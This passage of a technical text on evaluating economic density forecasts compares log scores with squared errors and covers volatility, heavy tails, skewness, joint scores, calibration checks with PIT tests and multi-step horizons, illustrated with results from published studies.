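A forecast whose width is right on average can still be too wide or too narrow most of the time. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.5 in half of all quarters and 1.5 in the other half. A model with constant volatility would settle on about 1.12, the square root of the average variance. Compared with a forecaster who knows the current volatility, it loses an average of 0.40 nats in calm quarters, where it is too wide, and 0.11 in turbulent ones, where it is too narrow. The average loss across all quarters is 0.26 nats. If the two forecasters had identical means, their squared errors would also be identical.

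Kiss, Mazur and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in US data in *Modelling the Relation between the US Real Economy and the Corporate Bond-Yield*. Their benchmark was an autoregression with constant volatility and normal shocks. They added stochastic volatility, which lets the size of shocks drift over time, and then shocks from a skewed Student-t distribution, which can be lopsided and have heavy tails. Each model made 211 forecasts per horizon, beginning with data up to 1965 and using the figures available on each forecast date. The table gives the one-quarter-ahead results. Squared errors are relative to the benchmark's, so values below 1 are better, and gains are in nats per forecast.

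| Variable | Squared error with stochastic volatility | Log-score gain | Squared error with skewed, heavy-tailed shocks as well | Log-score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.999 | 0.104 | 1.006 | 0.098 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.990 | 0.374 | 0.978 | 0.391 |
| Corporate bond spread | 1.006 | 0.303 | 0.975 | 0.329 |

For unemployment, stochastic volatility reduced squared error by 1 percent and raised the log score by 0.374 nats per forecast, or 79 nats over the whole evaluation sample. The improvement in the mean cannot account for that gain. For a normal forecast with the right width, multiplying the squared error by $r$ changes the expected log score by $-\tfrac12\ln r$, so a 1 percent reduction adds only 0.005 nats per forecast. A model with constant volatility would have to cut its squared error by more than half to gain 0.374.

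The GDP forecasts let us compare the effects of improving a forecast's mean and improving its width. The corporate bond spread, the gap between interest rates on corporate and government bonds, tends to rise before recessions. When Kiss and colleagues used it to predict GDP growth and kept volatility constant, squared error fell by 10.5 percent and the log score rose by 0.042. Stochastic volatility without the bond spread raised the log score by 0.104 and left squared error unchanged. Using both raised the log score by 0.166. The advantage of stochastic volatility shrank at longer horizons. Two years ahead, it had vanished or reversed for all three variables when the model used only a variable's own past.

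### Heavy tails

Two forecasts can have the same mean and the same standard deviation and still score very differently. The Student-t distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. With 5 degrees of freedom, and rescaled to a variance of 1, its density and log score are

$$f(y)=0.490\left(1+\frac{y^2}{3}\right)^{-3},\qquad \ln f(y)=-0.713-3\ln\left(1+\frac{y^2}{3}\right).$$

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Log score, normal | Log score, Student-t | Lead of the Student-t |
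|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −0.71 | 0.21 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.58 | −0.16 |
| 1.5 | −2.04 | −2.39 | −0.35 |
| 2 | −2.92 | −3.26 | −0.34 |
| 3 | −5.42 | −4.87 | 0.55 |
| 5 | −13.42 | −7.41 | 6.00 |

The Student-t scores higher than the normal when the outcome is within about 0.7 standard deviations of the centre or more than about 2.55 away, and the normal scores higher in between. The two densities have equal areas and equal variances, so the Student-t's extra probability in the peak and tails has to come from the regions between them, where moderately surprising outcomes fall. Far from the centre, the normal log score falls with the square of the distance, while the Student-t's falls only with its logarithm. Between 5 and 10 standard deviations, the normal log score falls by 37.5 nats and the Student-t's by 3.9.

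The average difference per period is much smaller than the 6-nat lead. If the outcomes come from the Student-t, the normal forecast loses an average of 0.047 nats per period, and if they come from the normal, the Student-t forecast loses 0.025. Over 40 quarters, either expected loss totals less than 2 nats. When the outcomes come from the Student-t, most of its expected lead comes from the roughly 2 percent of outcomes more than 2.55 standard deviations from the centre, so a short evaluation sample may contain none of them. One extreme quarter can also determine the result of the comparison.

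Heavy tails and changing volatility are hard to tell apart in a pooled sample. If we mix the calm and turbulent quarters of the earlier example, the combined outcomes have heavier tails than a normal distribution, although every quarter's shock is normal. Kiss and colleagues measured how well each feature can substitute for the other by computing log marginal likelihoods, which are total log scores that start from the prior. For unemployment, replacing normal shocks with Student-t shocks raised the log marginal likelihood by 15 nats with constant volatility but lowered it by 0.7 with stochastic volatility. For the bond spread, the same change raised it by 44 nats with constant volatility and by 0.4 with stochastic volatility.

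A heavy-tailed distribution with a constant scale gives the right frequency of large shocks but no information about when they are likely. Stochastic volatility can give both. With stochastic volatility in the model, the estimated degrees of freedom were about 27 for unemployment, which is very close to a normal distribution, and about 13 for the bond spread. Kiss and colleagues left out 2020 because they judged the pandemic's movements in unemployment and other series were better treated as outliers than as draws from a heavy-tailed distribution. Heavy tails might have scored better if the evaluation had included 2020.

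### Skewness

The Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund tend to publish lopsided forecast distributions, for example with more room for inflation to overshoot than to undershoot. One simple way to build such a distribution is to join two half-normal curves with different standard deviations at a common peak. With standard deviations of 0.47 on the left and 1.42 on the right, and a peak at −0.76, the result has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like the standard normal, but a long right tail.

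The skewed forecast scores 1.1 nats higher than the normal if the outcome is 3, but 6.7 nats lower if the outcome is −3. Both have the same point forecast, and its error is the same size for either outcome. A forecaster who says which side the risk is on therefore takes a large loss in score if she picks the wrong side.

In the US data of Kiss and colleagues, skewed, heavy-tailed shocks helped most for the corporate bond spread. Even for that series, they added only 0.026 nats per forecast to the gain from stochastic volatility one quarter ahead, or 5.5 nats over 211 forecasts. They added more at longer horizons.

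Skewness may matter more if it changes over time. Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, built a VAR in which the volatility and skewness of shocks both vary and can affect later output, inflation and the corporate bond spread. They used US data from 1875 to 2023 and scored forecasts made from the end of 1974 onwards. They compared the model with a restricted version, whose skewness and volatility vary but don't affect the economic variables, and with a version that has no skewness.

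For inflation, the full model's root mean squared error was 3 to 8 percent higher than the restricted model's at horizons of one to eight quarters, but its log score was 0.1 to 0.8 percent better. The full model did better than the model without skewness on both measures, with errors 2 to 4 percent smaller and log scores 0.3 to 1.3 percent better.

These log scores are weighted to emphasize outcomes in both tails, so their sum is not an LPBF. The percentages are also hard to interpret because they change with the units of the outcome. For output, the average is not very informative about normal times, because five consecutive pandemic-era quarters contributed 1,108 to the full model's cumulative lead over the restricted model.

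### Joint and marginal scores

When a model forecasts several variables, a researcher can score each one separately or all of them together. A marginal log score uses the predictive density of a single variable. A joint log score uses the density of the whole set of outcomes, which also depends on how the model expects the variables to move together. For two variables, the joint score splits into two parts:

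$$\ln p(x,y)=\ln p(x)+\ln p(y\mid x)$$

The joint score is the marginal score of $x$ plus the score of the forecast of $y$ given $x$. It equals the sum of the two marginal scores only if the forecast treats the variables as independent, or if knowing $x$ happens to leave the forecast density at $y$ unchanged.

Suppose output growth and employment growth are normal with correlation $\rho$. Two forecasters have the correct distribution for each variable separately, but one knows the correlation and the other assumes independence. Their marginal scores are identical in every period. On the joint score, the one who assumes independence loses $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$ nats per period on average, which is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.51 for 0.8. With a correlation of 0.8, the forecaster who knows it leads by 2.3 nats if both variables are two standard deviations below their means, as they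 might be in a recession. She trails by 15.5 nats if one is two standard deviations above its mean and the other is two below.

Kastner and Huber (2018), in *Sparse Bayesian Vector Autoregressions in Huge Dimensions*, found that the two kinds of score can favor different models. They estimated a VAR of 215 quarterly US series and made 100 one-quarter-ahead forecasts, starting in 1990. In their model, correlations between the forecast errors of different series come from common factors, which are shocks with changing volatility that hit many series at once. Without factors, the model treats the errors of different series as unrelated. The table gives total log scores over the 100 quarters under their preferred prior.

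| Score | No factors | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, 11 variables | −1,049 | −992 | −912 |
| Inflation alone | −101 | −110 | −108 |
| Short-term interest rate alone | −127 | −128 | −121 |
| Output growth alone | −3 | −7 | −9 |

Two factors raised the joint score by 137 nats, or 1.4 nats per quarter. A third factor lowered it to −926, and a fourth lowered it to −935. For inflation and output growth taken alone, the model without factors was the best of the three. Kastner and Huber explain that factors add many parameters to estimate, and that a marginal score does not reflect the correlations those parameters describe. The factors helped most during the 2008 financial crisis, when most measures of economic activity fell together.

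As Kastner and Huber stress, the best number of factors therefore depends on which variables the score includes. Someone who needs only an inflation forecast has no reason to prefer the two-factor model. A central bank that wants the probability of high inflation and high unemployment in the same quarter needs the correlations, so the joint score is the relevant one.

### Rankings by point forecast and by log score

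Researchers who report both kinds of ranking often find that the two differ. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, compared 12 VARs on monthly US data, using the roughly 240 versions of the data set released from 1999 onwards. All the models had stochastic volatility, but they differed in size, in whether they added summary measures of about 90 other series, and in whether their coefficients could change over time.

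For inflation one month ahead, the six models with constant coefficients ranked in the top six by root mean squared error and the bottom six by log score. The smallest model with changing coefficients ranked first by log score and tenth by squared error. A small constant-coefficient model with the extra summary measures ranked first by squared error and tenth by log score. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.55, on a scale where 1 means they agree completely and −1 means one reverses the other.

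The errors of the small changing-coefficient model were 8 percent larger than those of the model with the best point forecasts. For normal forecasts with the right widths, that would lower the log score by about 0.08 nats per month. But the model with the larger errors scored 0.09 higher, so the width and shape of its densities must have given it an advantage of roughly 0.17 nats per month.

The two criteria ranked the same 12 models much more similarly for unemployment, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A large model with constant coefficients and the extra summary measures came first on both. Disagreement between the criteria on one variable is therefore a poor guide to whether they will disagree on another, even when the models and the period are the same.

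Pfarrhofer also repeated the forecasts with the final, revised data instead of the figures available at the time. Forecasts from the original figures had wider distributions, because the models had to fill in missing recent values and carry the resulting uncertainty forward. For US inflation one month ahead, they scored 0.12 to 0.21 nats per month lower than forecasts from the revised data. For the euro area, the small constant-coefficient model ranked first of 12 by joint log score one month ahead with the final data but second to last with the original figures.

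Point and density rankings also differ in *Minnesota BART*. Its forecasts come from regression trees, which group past data by the values of the predictors and make a forecast for each group. The paper uses 22 quarterly US series with 13 lags of each, so a tree has 286 possible predictors to split on. The standard prior treats them all as equally likely. The paper proposes two alternatives, a sparse prior that concentrates on a few predictors and a "Minnesota" prior that favors recent values and a variable's own past.

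For GDP growth, the Minnesota prior had worse point forecasts than its rivals but the best log score. For the federal funds rate, the main US policy interest rate, the sparse prior had larger point forecast errors than a small linear VAR with stochastic volatility but the best log score at every horizon. For consumer price inflation, the standard prior with stochastic volatility had the best log score at all horizons except the shortest. The paper shows these results in charts without a table of scores, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

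## Calibration, sharpness and what a positive score leaves open

Two forecasters can reach the same log score even if one knows much more about what is coming, because she may misstate her uncertainty while the other states hers accurately. An LPBF near zero would not show this difference, so we have to split the expected log score into parts to see it.

### Three parts of the expected log score

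Suppose a forecaster makes many forecasts. Let $q$ be the density she announces, $\pi$ the density of outcomes in the periods when she announces $q$, and $\bar p$ the density of outcomes over all periods, regardless of her forecasts. If she is calibrated in the strictest sense, $\pi$ and $q$ are the same. For example, in the periods when she announces a normal distribution for inflation centred on 3 percent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, inflation has that distribution.

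Multiplying and dividing by the other two densities gives

$$\ln q(y)=\ln\bar p(y)+\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\bar p(y)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Now average over all her forecasts and their outcomes:

$$E\ln q(y)=-\underbrace{E\left[-\ln\bar p(y)\right]}_{\text{uncertainty}}+\underbrace{E\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\bar p(y)}\right]}_{\text{information}}-\underbrace{E\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right]}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

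Uncertainty depends only on how variable the outcome is, so it is the same for every forecaster. Information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\bar p$. It is zero for a forecaster who announces the same density every period and grows as the forecasts separate periods with high outcomes from those with low ones. Miscalibration is the average divergence between $\pi$ and $q$. Neither divergence can be negative. Gneiting and colleagues note that every proper score for forecasts of yes-or-no events has a similar split, which goes back to work of the 1970s and 1980s.

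Subtracting the benchmark's expected score from the candidate's removes the uncertainty:

$$E(d_t)=(\text{information}_A-\text{information}_B)-(\text{miscalibration}_A-\text{miscalibration}_B)$$

The LPBF per period therefore estimates the candidate's advantage in information less its excess miscalibration. If a forecaster's errors always have twice the variance she states, anyone who notices can remove the miscalibration by doubling the stated variance, without learning anything new about the economy. Improving the forecast's information requires better data or a better model.

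### An informed but overconfident forecaster

Suppose outcomes are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the benchmark forecast is this distribution every period. The benchmark is perfectly calibrated but contains no information. The candidate forecast uses a signal that explains 75 percent of the variance. Given the signal, the outcome is normal with a known mean and variance 0.25, so the information in the candidate forecast is $-\tfrac12\ln 0.25=0.693$ nats per period. If the candidate has the correct mean and variance, its miscalibration is zero and it leads the benchmark by an average of 0.693 nats per period.

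If she states a variance $k$ times too small, her miscalibration is $\tfrac12(k-1-\ln k)$. The last column of the table gives the share of outcomes that fall inside her 90 percent intervals.

| Candidate's stated variance | Information | Miscalibration | Lead over the benchmark | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (0.25) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 90% |
| Half the right value | 0.693 | 0.153 | 0.540 | 76% |
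| One-third | 0.693 | 0.451 | 0.242 | 66% |
| 1/3.7 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 61% |
| One-quarter | 0.693 | 0.807 | −0.114 | 59% |

If the candidate reports half the right variance, she still gains 0.540 nats per period, or about 22 nats over 40 quarters, against a benchmark with no calibration error. Her expected LPBF falls to zero only when she understates the variance by a factor of about 3.7. Even then the two forecasts are not equally useful, because correcting the candidate's variance would give a forecast that scores 0.693 nats per period higher than the benchmark, which cannot be improved without the signal. Overstating the variance lowers her score less, and she would have to overstate it almost tenfold to lose her lead.

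Whether the miscalibration matters depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose a bank holds reserves against outcomes down to the forecast's 5th percentile. If the forecast has half the right variance, outcomes fall below that percentile 12 percent of the time instead of 5. The bank would do better with the winning forecast than with the benchmark if it corrected the variance first, but it could hold too little in reserve if it used the forecast uncorrected.

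### Why a positive LPBF is only relative

The benchmark above was well calibrated, but in practice a benchmark may not be. If we replace it with a second forecaster who sees the same signal but states only a quarter of the correct variance, the half-variance forecaster leads by an average of 0.65 nats per period, the difference between the two miscalibration terms. After 40 quarters, the expected LPBF is 26 nats. With even prior odds, an LPBF of that size gives posterior odds of about 200 billion to one in her favor, but her 90 percent intervals still miss about a quarter of the outcomes.

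Such odds are conditional on one of the two models being true. A larger sample makes the odds more extreme without making the favored model any better. Adding a well-calibrated third forecaster would reveal the problem, but the comparison may not include one. An absolute check has to compare the forecasts with the outcomes, without a rival model.

### PIT histograms

The probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, provides a check on calibration. If the forecasts are right, PIT values should be uniform, and for one-step-ahead forecasts they should also be independent across periods.

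Gneiting and colleagues describe how to read a histogram of the values. A hump in the middle means the forecasts are too wide on average, as with the Australian DSGE model. A U shape often means they are too narrow, and a slope indicates bias. For the forecaster with half the right variance, each of the two outer bars in a ten-bar histogram would hold 18 percent of the outcomes instead of 10, and each of the two middle bars about 7 percent.

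The benchmark's PIT histogram would be flat, so by the PIT alone the benchmark, which has no information, looks better than the forecast that leads it by 0.540 nats per period. If the signal is independent over time, the benchmark's PIT values are also independent, so they don't show that a better forecast exists.

Comparing intervals of several widths gives similar evidence and can show which part of the forecast distribution is wrong. Gneiting and colleagues forecast wind speeds two hours ahead at an energy centre in the US Pacific Northwest, making 5,136 forecasts with each of three methods. For an autoregression with normal forecast distributions, the 50 percent intervals contained 55.6 percent of the wind speeds and the 90 percent intervals contained 90.4 percent. The forecasts were too wide in the middle and about right further out, so reducing the variance to correct the 50 percent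 intervals would have made the 90 percent intervals too narrow. This pattern suggests that the normal distribution had the wrong shape, and one with a sharper peak and heavier tails would probably have fitted better.

### Forecasts that pass the PIT check and are still wrong

A flat histogram is necessary for ideal forecasts but not sufficient. Gneiting and colleagues show this in a simulation of 10,000 periods. In each period, nature draws a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. There are four forecasters:

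- The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and announces the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always announces the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The unfocused forecaster announces an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it shifted by 1, up or down at random.
- The fourth forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, randomly uses one of three faulty forecasts. One is centred half a point too high, one is half a point too low, and one has the right centre but a variance of 1.69.

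| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Log-score lead over the climatological forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.34 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.23 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.22 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0 |

All four histograms are nearly flat, but the log score separates the forecasters, and decomposing it shows why each one loses. The climatological forecaster has no miscalibration. Her deficit of about 0.34 nats is the information in $\mu$, which is theoretically $\tfrac12\ln2=0.347$ nats.

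Hamill's forecaster loses both information and calibration. Anyone who knew her three faults could recognize and correct the inflated variance, so in that third of periods her loss is all miscalibration. When she states a variance of 1, nobody could tell from the forecast alone whether its mean was too high or too low, so most of her loss in those periods is lost information. Her expected loss against the ideal forecaster is 0.125 nats for either shifted forecast and 0.058 for the wide one, an average of 0.103. The histogram stays flat because her errors cancel when pooled.

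### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues address this problem with the rule of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. In the table, the ranking by interval width matches the ranking by log score. The split shows why the rule and the score agree under strict calibration. If $\pi$ equals $q$, the expected log score is the average of $\int q\ln q\,dy$, which depends only on how concentrated the forecasts are. For normal forecasts it equals −1.419 minus the average of $\ln\sigma$, so the sharper of two strictly calibrated forecasters has the higher expected score.

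A flat PIT histogram is a weaker condition than strict calibration, and the rule can fail under it. In one of their constructions, the outcome's true standard deviation is 1 in turbulent periods and 0.2 in calm ones, with equal numbers of each. A forecaster announces standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.38, using mixtures of two normals with a particular shape. She is overconfident in turbulent periods and too cautious in calm ones, and the errors offset each other exactly, so her pooled PIT values are uniform. Her forecasts are also sharper than the truth, with an average variance of 0.36 against 0.52. Someone who picked the sharpest forecaster with a flat histogram would therefore prefer her to one who announced the true distributions, even though she loses to the latter by about 0.14 nats per period.

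Separate histograms for calm and turbulent periods would reveal the flaw in her forecasts. More generally, a researcher can split the PIT values by anything known when the forecast was made, such as recent volatility or whether the economy was in recession. With 60 or 100 quarters of outcomes, though, the groups soon become too small to judge calibration.

### From PIT tests to Kullback–Leibler divergence

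Reading a histogram takes judgment, so researchers also use formal tests. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, connect Jeremy Berkowitz's popular 2001 test to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The test converts each PIT value into a $z$-value, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability equal to the PIT value. For a normal forecast, $z$ is the forecast error divided by the stated standard deviation.

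Moving from the outcome $y$ to $z$ rescales the true density $f$ and the forecast density $g$ by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change:

$$\ln f(y)-\ln g(y)=\ln p(z)-\ln\phi(z)$$

In terms of $z$, the forecast density is the standard normal $\phi$ and the unknown true density is $p$, so the divergence between the truth and the forecast equals the divergence between $p$ and $\phi$. If the forecast is right, the $z$-values should be independent standard normals. Berkowitz's test checks this by fitting a first-order autoregression with normal shocks to the $z$-values and comparing its likelihood with that of independent standard normals. Mitchell and Hall show that the test statistic is $2T$ times the estimated divergence, where $T$ is the number of forecasts.

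For the forecaster with half the right variance, the $z$-values have a variance of 2, and their divergence from the standard normal is $\tfrac12(2-1-\ln2)=0.153$, which equals her miscalibration. Over 40 quarters this contributes about 12 to the test statistic, whose 5 percent critical value is 7.8, so the test would usually detect the miscalibration. Because the fitted autoregression is normal, the test responds to the mean, variance and autocorrelation of the $z$-values but not to the shape of their distribution. A normal forecast with the right mean and variance would therefore usually pass even if the outcomes followed a Student-t distribution.

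Comparing two forecasts requires only their log scores, and Mitchell and Hall point out that both forecasts may be misspecified. They also point out that when forecasts are combined with weights based on the divergence, one forecast can receive all of the weight because it is better than the others, even if it is not correct.

They also write the comparison in terms of $z$-values, as the difference between the two estimated divergences, but prefer log scores because these need no estimate of $p$. The signal example suggests a stronger reason. The benchmark's $z$-values are independent standard normals, so its estimated divergence is zero, while the candidate's is 0.153. Comparing $z$-values therefore favors the benchmark, although comparing log scores favors the candidate by 0.540. The results differ because the identity above holds only if $f$ and $p$ use the same information, and an autoregression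 fitted to past $z$-values does not use the signal. The estimated divergence measures miscalibration plus whatever a forecaster could have learned from her own past errors.

### Evidence from stock returns

In *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007) computed both measures for 80 models of daily returns, which combined eight models of volatility with ten distributions for the daily shock. They estimated each model on a rolling window of 1,703 days and scored one-day-ahead forecasts for 1,700 days up to June 2003. They used point estimates of the parameters, so the differences in log score are a non-Bayesian version of the LPBF.

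For the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, all 80 models failed a more flexible version of Berkowitz's test at the 1 percent level. Four of them show how the two measures can disagree. The benchmark is GARCH, the volatility model in Geweke's exchange-rate comparison, with normal shocks. Component GARCH lets the effect of a shock on volatility fade slowly, and APARCH lets price falls affect volatility differently than price rises. The mixture combines two normal distributions, so it can be skewed and heavy-tailed.

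| Volatility model | Shocks | Divergence estimated from PIT values (nats per day) | Log-score lead over the benchmark (total nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | Normal | 0.0277 | 0 |
| Component GARCH | Mixture | 0.0056 | 28 |
| APARCH | Normal | 0.0193 | 51 |
| APARCH | Mixture | 0.0086 | 69 |

Component GARCH with mixture shocks had the smallest estimated divergence of all 80 models. By log score, it finished 24 nats behind APARCH with normal shocks, whose estimated divergence was more than three times as large. If the PIT-based estimates measure miscalibration well, APARCH must have had an information advantage of about 0.028 nats per day, presumably because the direction of recent price changes helps predict volatility. Replacing APARCH's normal shocks with the mixture improved both its log score and its estimated divergence. Bao and colleagues found the two rankings broadly consistent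 over all 80 models. They recommend the PIT version for judging whether a single model is adequate and the log score for comparing several.

Every model fails the test, but with 1,700 outcomes it can detect very small faults. The best model's estimated divergence of 0.0086 nats per day adds up to about 15 nats over the evaluation sample, much less than its 69-nat lead over the benchmark. A failed test shows that a model is wrong somewhere, but the estimated divergence gives a better idea of how much the fault matters.

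Geweke and Amisano (2010) applied both predictive likelihoods and the PIT to the same forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns from 1976 to 2005, and found that each identified strengths and weaknesses that the other did not reveal. They describe comparison by predictive likelihood as inherently Bayesian and evaluation by PIT as inherently frequentist. Predictive likelihoods change the odds between models, while a PIT test measures how often a correct model would produce PIT values at least as uneven as the observed ones, which requires no second model.

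Their companion paper gives a sense of the sizes involved. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, scored six models on 7,324 daily S&P 500 returns from December 1976 to December 2005, re-estimating each on a rolling window of 1,250 days. The winner was GARCH with Student-t shocks. Its lead over each of the others was:

| Model | Lead of GARCH with Student-t shocks (nats) |
|---|---|
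| Markov mixture, which switches between hidden states with different return distributions | 19 |
| Stochastic volatility | 143 |
| Exponential GARCH, which treats price rises and falls differently | 232 |
| GARCH with normal shocks | 257 |
| Independent normal returns with constant variance | 1,253 |

A lead of 19 nats means odds of more than 100 million to one, so a Bayesian who believed that one of the six models was true would be almost certain that the winner was the true one. Geweke and Amisano then tested that belief by averaging the models' densities, with fixed weights chosen to maximize the log score. If the winner were the true process, the best average in a long sample would give it all the weight. Instead, three models received substantial weights: the winner, exponential GARCH and the Markov mixture. When they chose the weights each day using only past performance, the average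 still beat the winner by nearly 50 nats.

Removing the Markov mixture from the best average lowered its log score by 31 nats, while removing the winner, the model with the highest individual score, lowered it by only 16. The winner was therefore the easiest of the three models to replace. The average also gives a minimum for how much a better model could improve the score, which the original ranking of six models could not. Unlike a PIT histogram, however, it does not show whether the winner's forecasts were too wide, too narrow or biased.

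## Comparing forecasts at longer horizons

Most of the comparisons so far scored forecasts for the next period only. Policymakers usually need to look further ahead, and *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting* gives one to three years as the range that matters most for economic policy. The log score works at any horizon, but a forecaster's lead can change in size or reverse as the horizon lengthens. Beyond one period, the sum of the differences in log score is also no longer a log Bayes factor.

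### Simulating the periods in between

In an autoregression, a forecast of inflation four quarters ahead depends on inflation in the three quarters in between, which nobody knows yet. The model's density for the fourth quarter is an average over all the courses that inflation could take until then, and a computer approximates it by simulation:

1. Take one posterior draw of the parameters.
2. Draw a random shock and use it to compute next period's value.
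3. Treat this value as if it had occurred, and continue in the same way up to the period just before the target.
4. Compute the density that the model gives to the actual outcome after this simulated course of events.
5. Repeat with the other posterior draws and average the densities.

As a formula,

$$p(y_{t+h}\mid y_{1:t})\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p\big(y_{t+h}\mid y_{1:t},\,\tilde y^{(i)}_{t+1:t+h-1},\,\theta_i\big),$$

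where $\tilde y^{(i)}_{t+1:t+h-1}$ are the simulated values for the periods in between. If volatility changes over time, the computer has to simulate its course as well.

Suppose inflation's deviation from its long-run mean is 0.8 times last quarter's deviation plus a normal shock with a standard deviation of 1, and we know these parameters. Inflation is now 2 points above its mean, and two quarters later it turns out to be 1 point above. First-quarter shocks of −1, 0 and 1 lead to deviations of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6. The means for the second quarter are then 0.48, 1.28 and 2.08, and the densities at the outcome are 0.348, 0.384 and 0.223. Their average, 0.318, approximates the density under the exact two-quarter forecast, which is normal with mean 1.28 and variance 1.64 and gives 0.304. Averaging over a few thousand random first-quarter shocks would come very close to the exact value. Using only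 the shock of 0 would give 0.384, which is too high because that forecast ignores uncertainty about the first quarter's shock and is too narrow.

Uncertainty about the parameters also matters more at longer horizons, because errors in them compound. After eight quarters, 6 percent of a deviation remains if the coefficient is 0.7, but 43 percent remains if it is 0.9. *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions* (2015) supports averaging over posterior draws here too, proving that in large samples the averaged forecast has a smaller expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth than a forecast that treats the parameter estimates as exact.

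### How the lead changes with the horizon

In the example with a coefficient of 0.8, the forecast $h$ quarters ahead is normal with mean $0.8^h$ times the current deviation and variance

$$\sigma_h^2=1+0.8^2+\dots+0.8^{2(h-1)}=\frac{1-0.8^{2h}}{1-0.8^2}.$$

As $h$ grows, the mean approaches zero and the variance approaches $1/(1-0.8^2)=2.78$. These are the mean and variance of the unconditional distribution, which describes inflation over the long run and ignores its current value. If the benchmark always announces this distribution, both forecasters are strictly calibrated, so the difference between their expected log scores depends only on their standard deviations:

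$$E(d)=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2.78}{\sigma_h^2}=-\frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1-0.8^{2h}\right)$$

The autoregression leads by 0.51 nats per forecast one quarter ahead, 0.09 four quarters ahead, and 0.01 eight quarters ahead. Even though it is exactly true in this example, its expected total lead over 40 forecasts falls from about 20 nats at one quarter to 0.6 at eight. A tiny lead at eight quarters is therefore not evidence against the autoregression.

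A badly specified model can also lead at short horizons and fall behind at longer ones. For example, a random walk predicts no change from the current value, and its forecast variance grows in proportion to the horizon. If the forecaster estimates the shock variance from one-quarter errors, the estimate is 1.11.

| Quarters ahead | Autoregression's lead over the unconditional distribution (nats per forecast) | Random walk's lead over the unconditional distribution |
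|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| 8 | 0.01 | −0.34 |

The autoregression, which is the true model, beats the random walk by only 0.05 nats one quarter ahead but by 0.36 nats eight quarters ahead. The random walk leaves out inflation's tendency to return to its mean, so its forecast variance at eight quarters is 8.9, almost twice the average squared error of its forecasts. At that horizon it does worse than the unconditional distribution, which ignores the current state of the economy and is almost as good as the autoregression.

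Rankings also change with the horizon in real data. Gerard and Nimark forecast the Australian economy with several models and computed the models' weights separately for each horizon. Factor VARs, which add a few summary measures of many other series to the variables of interest, had a combined weight of 3 percent for forecasts one quarter ahead, 43 percent at two quarters, and 98 percent at both four and eight. The weight on Bayesian VARs without these measures fell from 65 percent to zero.

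Pfarrhofer compared euro-area forecasts using the data available when each forecast was made. A large VAR with changing coefficients had the best joint log score for most of the sample at one month and one quarter ahead, but models with changing coefficients ranked last for most of the sample at one year ahead. The horizon can also matter more in some periods than in others. In *Marginalized predictive likelihood comparisons of linear Gaussian state-space models*, Warne, Coenen and Christoffel compared a Bayesian VAR, a DSGE model, a hybrid of the two and a random walk on euro-area data from 1999 to 2011. The Bayesian VAR generally forecast best, but its performance worsened substantially when the Great Recession began, especially at longer horizons.

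### Why summed h-step scores are not a Bayes factor

One-step densities multiply to the joint density of the whole evaluation sample because each forecast uses every outcome before the one it predicts. Two-step forecasts leave out the latest outcome each time. Their product is

$$p(y_3\mid y_1)\;p(y_4\mid y_1,y_2)\;p(y_5\mid y_1,y_2,y_3)\cdots$$

The next factor in the probability rule is $p(y_4\mid y_1,y_2,y_3)$, but the two-step forecast of $y_4$ does not use $y_3$. The product is therefore not the model's density for the data. It still integrates to one, so it is the density of some other process. For the autoregression above, that is a process in which odd-numbered and even-numbered quarters evolve independently.

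Suppose inflation has been exactly at its mean for two quarters. Under the autoregression, inflation 2 points above the mean in both of the next two quarters is about 600 times as probable as 2 points above followed by 2 points below, a difference of 6.4 nats in log probability. The two-step forecasts for these quarters are both centred on the mean, so their log scores have the same sum for either sequence. A Bayes factor would have to include the difference.

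A single $h$-step forecast has a Bayesian interpretation. Pajor and colleagues point out that the ratio of two models' densities for $y_{t+h}$ updates the odds for somebody who learns that outcome without seeing the ones in between. The ratios cannot be multiplied to keep updating those odds, however, because the next forecast uses data that this person has not seen. The forecasts also overlap, so a shock next quarter affects the errors of all $h$ forecasts whose span includes it and can influence the total several times. The overlap makes the differences serially correlated, which complicates tests.

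Gerard and Nimark's weights at each horizon are proportional to products of this kind. They are reasonable for combining forecasts, but we can read a weight as the probability that a model is true only at one quarter ahead, and only if we assume that one of the models is true and that all were equally plausible at the end of the training sample. The 84 percent weight of one factor VAR at eight quarters is therefore not the probability that this model is true.

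The average $h$-step difference is still useful because it estimates the gap in Kullback–Leibler divergence at horizon $h$, as it does for one-step forecasts.

### The log predictive density ratio

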